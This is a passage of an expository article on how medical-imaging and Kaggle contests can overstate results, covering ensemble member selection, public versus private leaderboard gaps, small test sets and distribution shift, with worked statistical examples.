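They combined the algorithms by stacking them with a logistic regression, whose elastic-net penalty shrinks the weights and can set some to zero. They fitted the regression on the training and leaderboard data and applied the fitted model once to each evaluation set. A second version also took the radiologist's decision as an input, coded as 1 if the radiologist had recalled the woman for more tests and 0 otherwise.

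The evaluation data therefore did not affect the ensemble's weights, but it did affect which models were included. The teams' final ranking was based on the Washington evaluation set, and Schaffter and colleagues describe the ensemble's members as the best models on that set. The number of members is less clear. Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, count 11 models from six teams in the published ensemble, perhaps because some teams contributed more than one.

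### Results in Washington and Stockholm

The second evaluation set came from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and covered 68,008 women, 780 of them with cancer. For each site, the table gives specificity at the sensitivity of a single radiologist, which was 85.9% in Washington and 77.1% for the first reader in Sweden.

| | Washington AUC | Washington specificity | Karolinska AUC | Karolinska specificity |
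|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry | 0.858 | 66.3% | 0.903 | 88.0% |
| Ensemble | 0.895 | 76.1% | 0.923 | 92.5% |
| Radiologist alone | – | 90.5% | – | 96.7% |
| Ensemble with radiologist | 0.942 | 92.0% | 0.942 | 98.5% |

Neither chance nor the choice of members plausibly explains the ensemble's gain of 0.037 in Washington. The gain was 6.7 times its standard error. If all 31 teams were equally good and their scores correlated at 0.9, the eight best would score about 0.005 too high on average and the single best entry about 0.009 too high, so selection would have raised the baseline's score more than the ensemble's. The actual inflation must be smaller, because the teams were far from equal and their median AUC was only 0.611.

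It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from combining. The best contest entry dates from before the eight teams refined their algorithms, but the ensemble contains the refined versions. During the refinement, one member overtook the contest's winner, and Schaffter and colleagues say this contributed to the ensemble's improvement. That member was based on a lesion detector that Ribli, Horváth and colleagues trained on a public mammogram collection and images from a university in Budapest (*Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, 2018). Isolating the benefit of combining would require comparing the ensemble with its best refined member, which the main article doesn't do.

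In Sweden, where nobody had chosen anything by score, the gain was 0.020. This was about half the gain in Washington, but there was also less room for improvement. The ensemble removed 21% of the best entry's wrongly ordered pairs in Sweden, compared with 26% in Washington. With 780 cancers, a gain of 0.020 is much larger than chance would plausibly produce, provided the two scores are about as closely correlated as they were in Washington.

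All the scores without a radiologist were higher in Sweden than in Washington, even though the contest's training data came from Washington. Schaffter and colleagues think the longer gaps between Swedish screening visits made the cancers easier to find. A shift like this can hide selection optimism, so the higher scores don't rule it out. The stable ranking is better evidence, as it was for the autism entries. The top 20 algorithms' AUCs at the two sites had a rank correlation of 0.98.

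### Adding the radiologist

Without the radiologist's decision, the ensemble was clearly worse than a single radiologist at both sites. When the ensemble included that decision, specificity in Washington rose from the radiologist's 90.5% (95% confidence interval 90.1% to 90.9%) to 92.0% (91.7% to 92.3%). Schaffter and colleagues calculate that this would cut recalls from 9.5% of women to 8%. In Sweden, specificity rose from the first reader's 96.7% to 98.5%.

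In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram and agree on a decision. When the organisers gave the ensemble this joint decision as an input, specificity was 98.1%, slightly below the 98.5% the two radiologists achieved alone. This is probably because the weights came from single American readers, so the ensemble gave too little weight to the more accurate joint decision. Refitting the weights on Swedish labels would probably have fixed this, but the result would no longer show how the ensemble performs when a hospital installs it unchanged. The organisers also calculated all these combinations from past decisions, and no radiologist saw the algorithms' output.

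### COVID-19 predictions on later patients

The COVID-19 DREAM Challenge separated its data by date. In *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation*, Yan, Schaffter and colleagues (2021) asked entrants to predict from the health records of University of Washington patients who would test positive for the virus, and which people who tested positive as outpatients would be hospitalized within 21 days.

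After the contest, the organisers built an ensemble for each question as follows:

1. They put all 108,500 tested patients in order of test date and retrained the entries on the earlier half.
2. They ran the retrained entries on the later half and took the ten best for the first question. For the second, they used entries from seven teams.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to combine these entries' outputs on the later half.
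4. They scored the ensembles on 12,870 new patients, tested between January 22 and March 19, 2021.

This order has the advantage that the logistic regression learned from patients the entries had not trained on. The mammography ensemble learned its weights partly from examinations that some of its members had trained on and might have memorised. That overlap could have produced poor weights, but it couldn't have inflated the final score.

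The table shows scores for the best single entry on the patients used to fit the ensemble, and for both the best single entry and the ensemble on new patients. AP is average precision, here the area under the precision-recall curve.

| | Best entry, fitting patients | Best entry, new patients | Ensemble, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, AUC | 0.776 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| Positive test, AP | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
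| Hospital admission, AUC | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.740 |
| Hospital admission, AP | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.286 |

The ensemble had the higher AUC but the lower average precision for positive tests, and the reverse for hospital admission. The main article doesn't give the ensembles' scores on the patients used to fit them, so we can't tell how much the fitting would have inflated those scores.

### The missing uncertainty in the COVID-19 results

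The published confidence intervals make these differences look more certain than they are. For hospital admission, the ensemble's AUC of 0.740 has a 95% interval of 0.739 to 0.742, but only 16 of the new patients were admitted. An AUC based on 16 cases has a standard error of about 0.07, so a realistic interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.88.

Yan and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means scoring the models on many random resamples of the patients. The published intervals are about as wide as intervals for the average of 1,000 resampled scores would be. Resampling more often can make an interval for that average arbitrarily narrow without adding any patients.

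With realistic standard errors, the ensemble's 0.032 shortfall against the best entry on hospital admission means very little. Selection may even explain the best entry's lead. It is unclear from the article whether "best" means best on the fitting patients or on the new ones. If it means best on the new ones, and the seven entries were equally good with scores correlated at 0.9, the top score would be about 0.03 too high, almost the whole difference.

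There were 278 positive tests, and each AUC for predicting them has a standard error of about 0.018. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.8 to 0.9, the ensemble's gain of 0.015 is 1.4 to 1.9 standard errors of the difference. A small real benefit is plausible but not established. Yan and colleagues add that the ensemble significantly beat the best entry in 10 of 13 demographic subgroups. This adds little evidence, because the subgroups by age, sex, race and ethnicity overlap and are drawn from the same 12,870 people.

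The best entry's AUC for positive tests fell from 0.776 to 0.699, too large a drop to be explained by chance or selection. The fitting half had roughly 2,000 positive patients, so even the best of ten independent scores on it would be less than 0.01 too high. The entries were trained on patients tested before August 2020, and both testing and the epidemic changed in the following months. Within the fitting half, all ten entries had already scored significantly better on the first third of patients than on the rest.

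Scores fell further in the contest itself. The best AUC on the hospital question was 0.982 in the first four weeks, but only 0.804 after the organisers updated the data. Yan and colleagues warn that the first dataset was small and the top team had submitted repeatedly, which created a high risk of overfitting. Some versions of the data also contained duplicate records, which may have raised scores.

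### An unweighted vote on stroke scans

*DeepISLES* (De la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) combined the algorithms of three top-ranked teams from the ISLES'22 stroke contest, SEALS, NVAUTO and SWAN, by majority vote on each voxel, so the ensemble has no fitted weights. The teams had trained on 250 scans from two European hospitals. The organisers ranked them on 150 scans from those hospitals and a third one, so the scores on those 150 scans determined which algorithms were included. SWAN had tied for third place with another team, and the organisers chose it after trying other ways of computing the ranking.

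They then tested the ensemble on 1,685 scans from Johns Hopkins, an American hospital that had not taken part in the contest. The F1 score in the table counts whole areas of damage instead of voxels and falls when an algorithm misses an area or reports a false one.

| Johns Hopkins scans | Median Dice | 5th percentile of Dice | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepISLES | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| SEALS | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
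| NVAUTO | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| SWAN | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The vote was significantly better than every member on both measures, but with 1,685 scans even a tiny consistent difference is significant. The vote's median Dice equals NVAUTO's to two decimals, and NVAUTO did slightly better on the hardest scans. The practical benefit of the ensemble is that it did well both at outlining damage, as NVAUTO did, and at finding separate areas of it, as SEALS did. Each member was already an ensemble, with 15 networks in NVAUTO's case, which may be why combining them added so little. The paper's abstract reports a 7.4% improvement in Dice, but that is over DAGMNet, an earlier network trained on Johns Hopkins data, not over the ensemble's members.

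The ensemble had the same median scores, 0.82 and 0.86, on the 150 contest scans as on the Johns Hopkins scans. Choosing its members on the contest scans therefore did not visibly inflate its scores there, although a small inflation could have gone unnoticed if the Johns Hopkins scans were easier.

### A sequestered test set that also picked the members

PANORAMA, a contest on detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans, shows why the choice of ensemble members should be traced separately. The final AI system was an ensemble of the three best algorithms, according to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, report that the system had an AUC of 0.92 on 1,130 patients. On 391 of these patients, it also scored 0.92, against 0.88 for 68 radiologists.

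PANORAMA's *Data Splits* page assigns the hidden testing cohort both to picking the top five algorithms and to comparing AI with radiologists. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, correctly praise the test data as completely independent of the training and tuning data, but under this plan the test data were not independent of the choice of algorithms. The winning team's paper, Liu, Gao and Grbic (2025), *AI-assisted Early Detection of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma on Contrast-enhanced CT*, gives a final ranking based on 957 test cases, which probably include most of the same patients.

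The resulting bias is probably small. The published interval for the ensemble's AUC, 0.90 to 0.93, implies a standard error of about 0.008. If the organisers had picked the three highest scorers from ten equally good algorithms whose scores correlated at 0.9, those three would score about 0.003 too high on average, which is far too little to explain the ensemble's lead of 0.04 over the radiologists.

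These scores do not show that combining algorithms helped. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.92, while the winning algorithm alone had 0.926 on the 957 cases and the basic program that the organisers gave all entrants had 0.922. The ensemble was scored on a different number of patients, so all three would need to be tested on one new group to establish whether combining helped.

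## Public and private leaderboard scores compared across contests

Kaggle participants can adapt their models to the public score while a contest runs, but not to the private one. A gap between the two scores may therefore be a sign of overfitting, and researchers can measure it for thousands of submissions without rerunning any models.

Two studies that compared public and private leaderboard scores have mostly compatible results, although they seem to disagree. One covered 120 contests on many subjects and found little overfitting. The other covered eight medical imaging contests and found that the best entries in six of them had reached diminishing returns. The studies measured different things, on test sets of very different sizes.

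### 120 Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) uses Kaggle's published records of classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. It includes only scoring measures that at least ten contests had used, which leaves 34 contests scored by accuracy, 40 by AUC and 46 by three other measures.

In a standard Kaggle contest, the public and private parts are a random split of one test set, and participants don't know which cases belong to which part. Distribution shift should therefore not affect the gap. Roelofs and colleagues examined the accuracy contests in three steps:

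1. They plotted the private score of every submission against its public score, and averaged the difference, public minus private, over each contest.
2. They repeated the plot for the 10% of submissions with the best public scores, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public cases.
3. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the test cases would produce a gap at least as large.

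In 33 of the 34 contests, the points in the first plot lay close to the diagonal, where the public and private scores are equal. The average gaps were spread evenly on both sides of zero and were within 2 percentage points in all but five contests.

The results of the second step were more mixed. In two of the four accuracy-scored contests with the most submissions, public and private scores were about equal. In a contest on insurance purchases, the top public scores were about 1 point higher than the private scores, and in one on speech recognition they were about 1 point lower.

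The insurance gap is small, but chance doesn't explain it. With 59,657 public cases, 139,199 private ones and accuracies around 55%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the gap is about four standard errors. Picking the top 10% by public score inflates those scores by only about 0.1 points if the submissions' scores correlate at 0.9. Participants probably adapted a little to the public cases, unless the split was not quite random. The effect is still far below the worst case, in which the random-vote method, with the same number of submissions and public cases, could raise a yes-or-no score from 50% to about 70%.

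Overfitting can't explain the gap in the speech contest, because the private scores were better than the public ones. The contest had only 3,171 public cases, so the gap could be due to chance.

In the third step, most of the four contests had more large gaps than random splitting predicts. Large gaps were most common in the top 10%, less common among all submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce this order, since a first submission can't have benefited from earlier scores. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that their calculation ignores the similarity between submissions, and that with very large test sets it detects gaps too small to matter. They conclude that some contests show mild overfitting and that its effect is always small.

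The direction of the gap between public and private scores also depends on which score is used to select the submissions. Blum and Hardt plotted the 50 submissions with the best private scores, out of 1,785 in a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 3,600 public and 8,400 private cases. These 50 did slightly worse on the public cases, but this isn't evidence against overfitting, because selecting by private score favours submissions that were lucky on the private cases.

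### The contests that the large study set aside

The five accuracy contests with large gaps all had unusual test data. Three had test sets of 500 cases or fewer. The organiser of a fourth, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, confirmed that the split was not truly random. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The gap also shrank among the best submissions to these contests, where overfitting should have been worst. Roelofs and colleagues therefore treated the five contests as outliers. Their appendix lists 19 outliers across the five scoring measures.

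This is a reasonable choice for a study of overfitting, because a non-random split mixes it with distribution shift. But it removes a large share of the medical contests. At least eight of the 120 contests concerned disease, and Roelofs and colleagues classed four of them as outliers, compared with 15 of the other 112:

- A contest on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans had test data from 58 people, and the split between public and private data was not random.
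- A lung cancer contest and a cervical cancer contest each released their test data in two stages. In the lung cancer contest, the data for the two stages came from different distributions.
- A contest on classifying genetic mutations in cancer added a second stage because a team had found the test data, with labels, on a public website.

Of the other four contests, one was on cancer in tissue images, one was on diabetes, and two were on seizures. One of the seizure contests supplied the algorithms for the 1,482 ensembles. The tissue contest had more than 57,000 test images.

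Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting to a leaderboard, though they say a firm recommendation would need more research. The median medical imaging contest has 102 test cases.

### Eight medical imaging contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight Kaggle contests to see whether the differences between top entries are large enough to be meaningful. Five contests were on detecting disease and three were on outlining structures in images.

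*Evaluation noise* is how much the difference between public and private scores varies across a contest's entries. If one entry gains 2 points on the private set and another loses 2, the evaluation is noisy even though the average change is zero.

The *winner gap* is the difference between the winner's score and the score of the entry that just makes the top 10%. If this gap is smaller than the noise, the contest has reached diminishing returns, because a new set of patients could change the scores by more than the gap.

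Six of the eight contests fell into this category, and in five of them the noise exceeded the winner gap. The article names only four of those five, on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain. The fifth was probably an outlining contest, because the five contests on detecting disease were these four and one on COVID-19.

In the sixth contest, on outlining pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), entries scored worse on the private set than on the public one, and the drop was larger than the winner gap. Only the COVID-19 contest and one on outlining nerves in ultrasound images had a winner gap larger than the noise.

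The two studies use opposite signs for the difference between public and private scores. In Varoquaux and Cheplygina's figure, a positive difference means a better private score, so overfitting would appear as a negative difference. Roelofs and colleagues subtract the private score from the public one, so overfitting appears as a positive difference.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe the drop in pneumothorax scores as overfitting, but they note in their figure caption that such a shift can indicate either overfitting or dataset bias. Comparing the drops for each team's first and later submissions would help to separate the two. First submissions should have dropped as much as later ones if the private patients were simply harder, but less if teams had adapted to the public patients. The main article doesn't include this comparison.

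The preprint, *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* (2021), covered only four contests and found diminishing returns in three. It labels one contest "lung tumor segmentation" but links to the pneumothorax contest, so a reader who combines the preprint with the published version could count that contest twice.

### How both findings can be true

Even without overfitting, a contest can be too noisy to separate its best entries. Suppose every entry has a true accuracy of about 80%, the entries' scores correlate at 0.9, and nobody adapts to the leaderboard. The table gives the typical size of two chance effects, in percentage points, when the public and private sets are equally large.

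| Patients in each set | Gap shared by all entries | Spread of gaps between entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Entries in a contest share a gap between their public and private scores when one test set happens to contain easier patients. This shared gap can go in either direction, so it averages out over many contests, and Roelofs and colleagues would correctly report no systematic overfitting. The gap also varies between entries in the same contest. This spread doesn't average out within the contest, and it affects the ranking. A 1-point gap for the winner is four times the spread when each set has 5,000 patients, but little more than half the spread when each has 100.

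The spread of the gaps between public and private scores also indicates how much luck inflates the top score. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the two test sets are equally large, the luck in each entry's score has a standard deviation of 1.8/√2, or about 1.27 points. The highest score among 100 equally good entries would then be too high by 2.51 × 1.27, or about 3.2 points, on average. The top score can therefore be inflated even when the average gap is zero.

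The winner gap, between the winner and the entry at the 10% mark, is partly luck. If 350 entries were equally good, the winner would on average score 2.9 standard deviations above their common true score, and the entry at the 10% mark would score 1.3 above it. That gap of 1.6 standard deviations is slightly larger than the spread of public-private differences, which is √2, or about 1.4. A winner gap that only just exceeds this spread is therefore weak evidence that the winner is better. If the gap is smaller than the spread, the top entries may still differ in quality, but the contest's scores are too noisy for a reliable ranking.

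The schizophrenia and lung cancer contests appear in both studies. Roelofs and colleagues classed them as outliers, while Varoquaux and Cheplygina counted them among the contests with diminishing returns. The studies differ on whether the contests were suitable for the question being asked, not on what happened in them.

### How far test size explains the difference

The contests with published test set sizes only partly fit the expected pattern of stable scores on large sets and unstable scores on small ones, so size is not the whole explanation.

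| Contest | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue images | 57,458 images | Not an outlier |
| Diabetes | 4,979 cases | Not an outlier |
| Nerves in ultrasound | 5,500 images | Winner gap larger than noise |
| Pneumothorax | Up to 6,000 images | Drop larger than winner gap |
| Lung cancer | Up to 1,000 scans | Outlier; noise larger than winner gap |
| Schizophrenia | 58 people | Outlier; noise larger than winner gap |

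A small test set makes a large gap between public and private scores more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The nerve and pneumothorax contests had similar numbers of images but opposite results. Some contests outside medicine also had small test sets without a large average gap. One on recognising objects in photographs had only 300 public images, and one on the tone of reviews had 50 public and 50 private cases.

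Reported test set sizes can also be misleading. For the schizophrenia contest, Varoquaux and Cheplygina's preprint gives a test size of 120, while Roelofs and colleagues give 119,749 in an appendix table and mention 58 people in their text. The number of people matters most for judging how well an algorithm diagnoses new patients. For the contest on predicting votes, which had the most submissions of any scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues give about 249,000 cases in each part of the test set in the main text but 696 in the appendix. If 696 is correct, their clearest example of a contest without overfitting had a fairly small test set and 35,247 submissions.

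Test size explains much of the noise, but how organisers split the data also matters, and small contests seem more likely to have flawed splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set.

### Heart sounds and a changing ranking

The 2022 PhysioNet contest asked teams to detect heart murmurs in recordings, mostly of children, from two screening programmes in Brazil. In *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, McDonald, Gales and Agarwal (2024) describe the contest's design and their own entry, which won first prize in both tasks. The organisers released 60% of the data for training, kept 10% as a validation set and reserved 30% for the final test. Teams could score their algorithms on the validation set throughout the contest, but the organisers ran each entry only once on the test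 set.

The data covered 1,568 patient visits, so the validation set had about 157 visits and the test set about 470. Roughly 30 of the validation visits would have involved a murmur. In the contest's weighted accuracy, a murmur counted five times as much as a healthy recording, and a recording too poor to judge counted three times as much. Classifying a single murmur correctly or incorrectly could therefore change a team's validation score by almost 2 points.

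If an algorithm recognises 80% of murmurs and 90% of healthy recordings, the standard error of its score would be about 4 points on the validation set and 2.4 on the test set. Two equally good algorithms whose scores correlate at 0.9 would typically differ by almost 2 points on the validation set by chance. Closely matched teams could easily swap ranks on the test set even if none of them had overfitted.

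A different share of murmurs can reorder teams as well. In an invented example, algorithm X recognises 90% of murmurs and 75% of healthy recordings, while algorithm Y recognises 80% and 87%. Leaving out the unclear recordings, their weighted accuracies are:

| Share of visits with a murmur | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| 15% | 82.0% | 83.7% |

X leads on the first set and Y on the second, although neither algorithm has changed. If the first set is the validation set, X's fall to second place might look like overfitting. An organiser could check by comparing the rates for murmurs and for healthy recordings separately, because these rates don't depend on how common murmurs are.

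Roelofs and colleagues decided not to study rank changes because, when many teams have nearly equal scores, small chance differences can move a team many places. Rank changes matter to teams competing for prizes, but they are poor evidence of overfitting unless the scores changed by more than chance and prevalence can explain.

### Drug approvals and an overlapping private score

The drug company Novartis held an internal contest in 2019 and 2020 on predicting which drugs would win regulatory approval after mid-stage trials. More than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models. Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting drug approvals*, plotted the public score of each team's best submission against its private score. They found that the points lay very close to the diagonal and concluded there was little evidence of overfitting.

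However, the public score covered half of the test set and the private score covered all of it. Log loss, the contest's main measure, averages a penalty over all cases, so with two equal halves

private score = ½ × public score + ½ × score on the hidden half.

The private score is the average of the scores on the public and hidden halves, so the difference between private and public scores is half the difference between the two halves. If a team's log loss were 0.02 worse on the hidden half than on the public half, the plot would show a change of only 0.01. Siah and colleagues could remove the overlap without running any model again, because the score on the hidden half is twice the private score minus the public score.

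With this overlap, a team that kept a change because it improved the public score would also carry half of any lucky gain into its private score. Teams averaged about 60 submissions. The test set had 1,998 drug-disease combinations, of which 186 led to approval. At an AUC of 0.88, choosing the best of 60 equally good models whose scores correlate at 0.9 would inflate the AUC on the public half by about 0.017 and the private AUC by about half that.

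Inflation of less than 0.01 wouldn't change the main result. The winning model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the runner-up and 0.78 for a baseline from earlier research. This ensemble took a weighted average of predictions from two kinds of model, which the team then adjusted using its knowledge of drug development. For instance, the team scaled down predictions for recent trials because approval within two years seemed unlikely. The article doesn't report a separate public-private gap for changes to the ensemble weights or for these adjustments.

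The plot also can't show the effect of changes over time. The teams trained their models on outcomes from before 2016, and the organisers calculated both the public and private scores from later outcomes. If drug development changed after 2015, the change would lower both scores and leave the points on the diagonal.

### Newer comparisons and very small private sets

In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) analysed 15 years of the platform's data and also concluded that participants' models generalise well on average. OpenAI found exceptions when it built a benchmark for AI agents from past Kaggle contests. Some submissions had overfitted the public leaderboard, so OpenAI compared the agents with the private one.

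A private set can also be too small to show whether an entry has overfitted the public one. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search engine leaderboard with 5,793 public queries, where the organisers also tested entries on 45 private queries. The best public entry was expected to rank third or fourth on the private queries, depending on the measure. The drop could be a sign of overfitting, but with so few queries, the entry's rank also varied widely when the organisers resampled them. A medical contest with 45 private patients would have the same problem.

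### What a small average gap can hide

The average gap between public and private scores across all submissions is a poor guide to the gap for the top submission. Suppose a contest has 1,000 equally good submissions, each 80% accurate, with scores that correlate at 0.9 on 200 public patients. Apart from luck shared by all submissions, the average gap will be close to zero. But the best public score will be about 2.9 points too high on average, and the top 10% of public scores will be about 1.6 points too high. Correcting the top score would change the average gap by 0.003 points.

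Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10%, which helps but still dilutes the effect. A more direct check would take the public leader from each of many contests, measure how far its score dropped on the private set, and average the drops separately for small and large test sets. In the autism contest, the entries with the highest public scores lost their advantage on the private set.

Researchers need a third set of patients, not just a comparison of public and private scores, to measure how much luck inflated the top private score. The same is true for the score of an ensemble assembled later using the private labels.

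Leaderboard records also rarely show whether ensemble tuning caused a gap. Kaggle's data include the total score of each submission, but not whether the team changed its ensemble weights, retrained a model or corrected an error. To isolate tuning, researchers would need the stored predictions of each team's models. They could then build one ensemble with weights chosen by cross-validation and another with weights chosen by public score, and compare how much each ensemble's score drops on the private set. Because both ensembles would contain the same models and be tested on the same patients, any difference between the drops would come from the choice of weights or from chance.

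Kaggle results may not carry over to research papers. Kaggle participants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have reason to distrust small gains in the public score. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that a private test set exposes overfitting in contests, but that published studies often have no such check.

### Claims of better performance in published papers

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference to examine how often small test sets leave claims of outperforming earlier methods unsupported. More than 80% of the papers made such a claim, but only 13% of the 126 papers on classifying images and 10% of the 221 on outlining structures tested for statistical significance.

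For each paper with the necessary data, they used the reported scores and the size of the test set to estimate the probability that the top-ranked method was not truly better than the second. They call this the probability of a false claim.

| | Classification | Outlining |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median difference in score | 0.01 accuracy | 0.01 Dice |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
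| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

These percentages mean that in 86% of the classification papers, the chance of a false claim was higher than the conventional limit of 5%, not that 86% of the claims are false.

The probability depends heavily on how similar the two methods are. Suppose exactly one of them is right on a share d of the images. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about √(d/n) on n images, and the probability of a false claim for an observed difference δ is approximately

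Φ(−δ / √(d/n)).

With 500 images, a difference of 0.01 and d = 0.15, this gives 28%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 4,000 images, which matches Christodoulou and colleagues' finding that a typical classification paper would need a test set at least eight times as large. For outlining, they found that a Dice difference of 0.01 requires about ten times the median test set size of 62 images. Outlining needs fewer images because each image gives a detailed score instead of only a right or wrong answer.

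The papers did not report how similar their methods were, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets. They repeated the analysis assuming higher and lower similarity and reached the same overall conclusion. For ensembles that share most of their members, d can be much smaller than 0.15. If exactly one of two ensembles is right on only 2% of images, the formula requires about 540 images to support a difference of 0.01.

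That calculation assumes that nobody chose the methods by their test scores. Christodoulou and colleagues warn that researchers often test several models on the same images and report the best, which makes a false claim more likely than their estimate implies. If a team reports the best of 20 ensembles, even a difference that passes the 5% limit may result from choosing the highest score. Readers can't correct for this unless the paper says how many ensembles the team tried.

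## Tests on new patients and new hospitals

An ensemble may score lower at a new hospital because selection inflated its original score, because of distribution shift, or both. Testing it on new patients from the original source helps to separate the two. Since the hospital is unchanged, a drop on these patients can come from selection or chance. Any further drop at the new hospital can come from distribution shift or chance, but not from selection, provided nobody used the scores from either test to choose anything.

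The 2025 PhysioNet contest allows both comparisons for 65 teams. Teams had to detect Chagas disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Chagas is a parasitic infection, found mainly in Latin America, that can damage the heart years later. Brazil has too few blood tests to screen everyone, so Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues asked teams to work out who should be tested first (*Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*, 2026).

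### A score that depends on prevalence

The contest score is the share of infected patients whom an algorithm ranks in the top 5% of all patients by likelihood of infection. A random ranking scores 0.05 on average. If more than 5% of patients are infected, even a perfect ranking cannot place them all in the top 5%, so the highest possible score is 0.05 divided by the prevalence.

The table shows how this affects a hypothetical algorithm with an AUC of 0.77, assuming its outputs are normally distributed with the same spread for infected and uninfected patients.

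| Prevalence | Highest possible score | Invented algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The algorithm separates the two groups equally well in every row. Its score falls only because the number of infected patients rises while the number of places stays the same.

According to a preprint by Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), the share of infected recordings in the contest's hidden data was originally 55% in the validation set, and 50%, 28.5% and 2% in the three parts of the test set. The organisers added slightly altered copies of uninfected recordings until every part had a prevalence of about 2%, so prevalence can't explain the differences between the scores below.

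The copies make the test data look more informative than they are. One part of the test set had 560 original recordings, half of them uninfected, and copying increased it to 13,720. An algorithm that scores 0.30 there ranks 84 infected and 602 uninfected recordings in its top 5%. Those 602 come from only about a dozen originals, so a few unusual ECGs can noticeably change a team's score.

### Four scores for each team

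Teams trained on public data and could have up to ten entries scored on the validation set during the official phase. The organisers then ran one entry per team on the test set. The validation recordings came from REDS-II, a Brazilian database that also supplied part of the test set. The rest came from SaMi-Trop 3, which had similar patients but different ECG machines, and from ELSA-Brasil, where most infected people had no symptoms.

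| Team | REDS-II, validation | REDS-II, test | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio (1st) | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
| DlaskaLabMUI (2nd) | 0.440 | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 |
| Ahus AIM (5th) | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.093 |
| CinCo Amigos (7th) | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.164 |
| Bug Busters (14th) | 0.369 | 0.271 | 0.319 | 0.082 |
| CeZIS (unranked) | 0.386 | 0.279 | 0.324 | 0.118 |
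| BAPORLab (unranked) | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.308 | 0.100 |
| Median of 65 teams | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |

CeZIS and BAPORLab both lost about 0.27 from validation to ELSA-Brasil, but the second column shows that their losses arose differently. CeZIS lost 0.107 on new recordings from the same source, so selection or chance accounts for a large part of its fall. BAPORLab lost almost nothing on those recordings, so nearly all of its fall came with the change of source. CeZIS also scored higher on SaMi-Trop 3 than on the REDS-II test recordings, so a new source doesn't always lower a score.

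One team's drop in score isn't enough to tell selection from chance. Across the 65 teams, the change in score from REDS-II validation to REDS-II test had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and four teams lost more than 0.10.

### The best validation scores fell furthest

The median score fell by only 0.004 between the two REDS-II sets. In their conference paper, Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) attribute this fall to "sequential overfitting" from repeated scoring on the validation set. A change of 0.004 is too small to support that explanation, but the median doesn't show how the leading teams' scores changed. The next table groups the teams by validation score and averages the published scores in each group.

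| Validation score | Teams | REDS-II, validation | REDS-II, test | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.37 | 11 | 0.404 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.108 |
| 0.33–0.37 | 9 | 0.352 | 0.311 | 0.260 | 0.110 |
| 0.20–0.33 | 29 | 0.275 | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.098 |
| Below 0.20 | 16 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.075 |

The 29 teams in the third row lost only 0.009 from validation to test, so the REDS-II test recordings were not much harder than the validation ones. The top 11 lost 0.082. Some of that drop comes from each team choosing among its own entries by validation score, and the rest from sorting the teams by that score.

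The average score of these 11 teams did not fall further on SaMi-Trop 3. Someone who compared only their validation and SaMi-Trop 3 scores would have blamed the different ECG machines for a fall of 0.083 that had already happened on the old source.

Luck may not be the whole explanation. The ten best teams on the REDS-II test recordings averaged 0.366 there and 0.378 in validation. These teams were probably lucky in the test, so their validation scores should have been lower than their test scores. Either the validation recordings suited strong algorithms, or repeated scoring had inflated many teams' validation results. PhysioNet's *cinc paper checklist* asks teams not to quote validation scores or claim any ranking except the official one.

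The same-source test may also have included patients who were not new. REDS-II has 1,979 recordings from 631 patients, and Reyna and colleagues don't state whether they kept all of a patient's recordings in the same set. If they didn't, the comparison could understate selection optimism.

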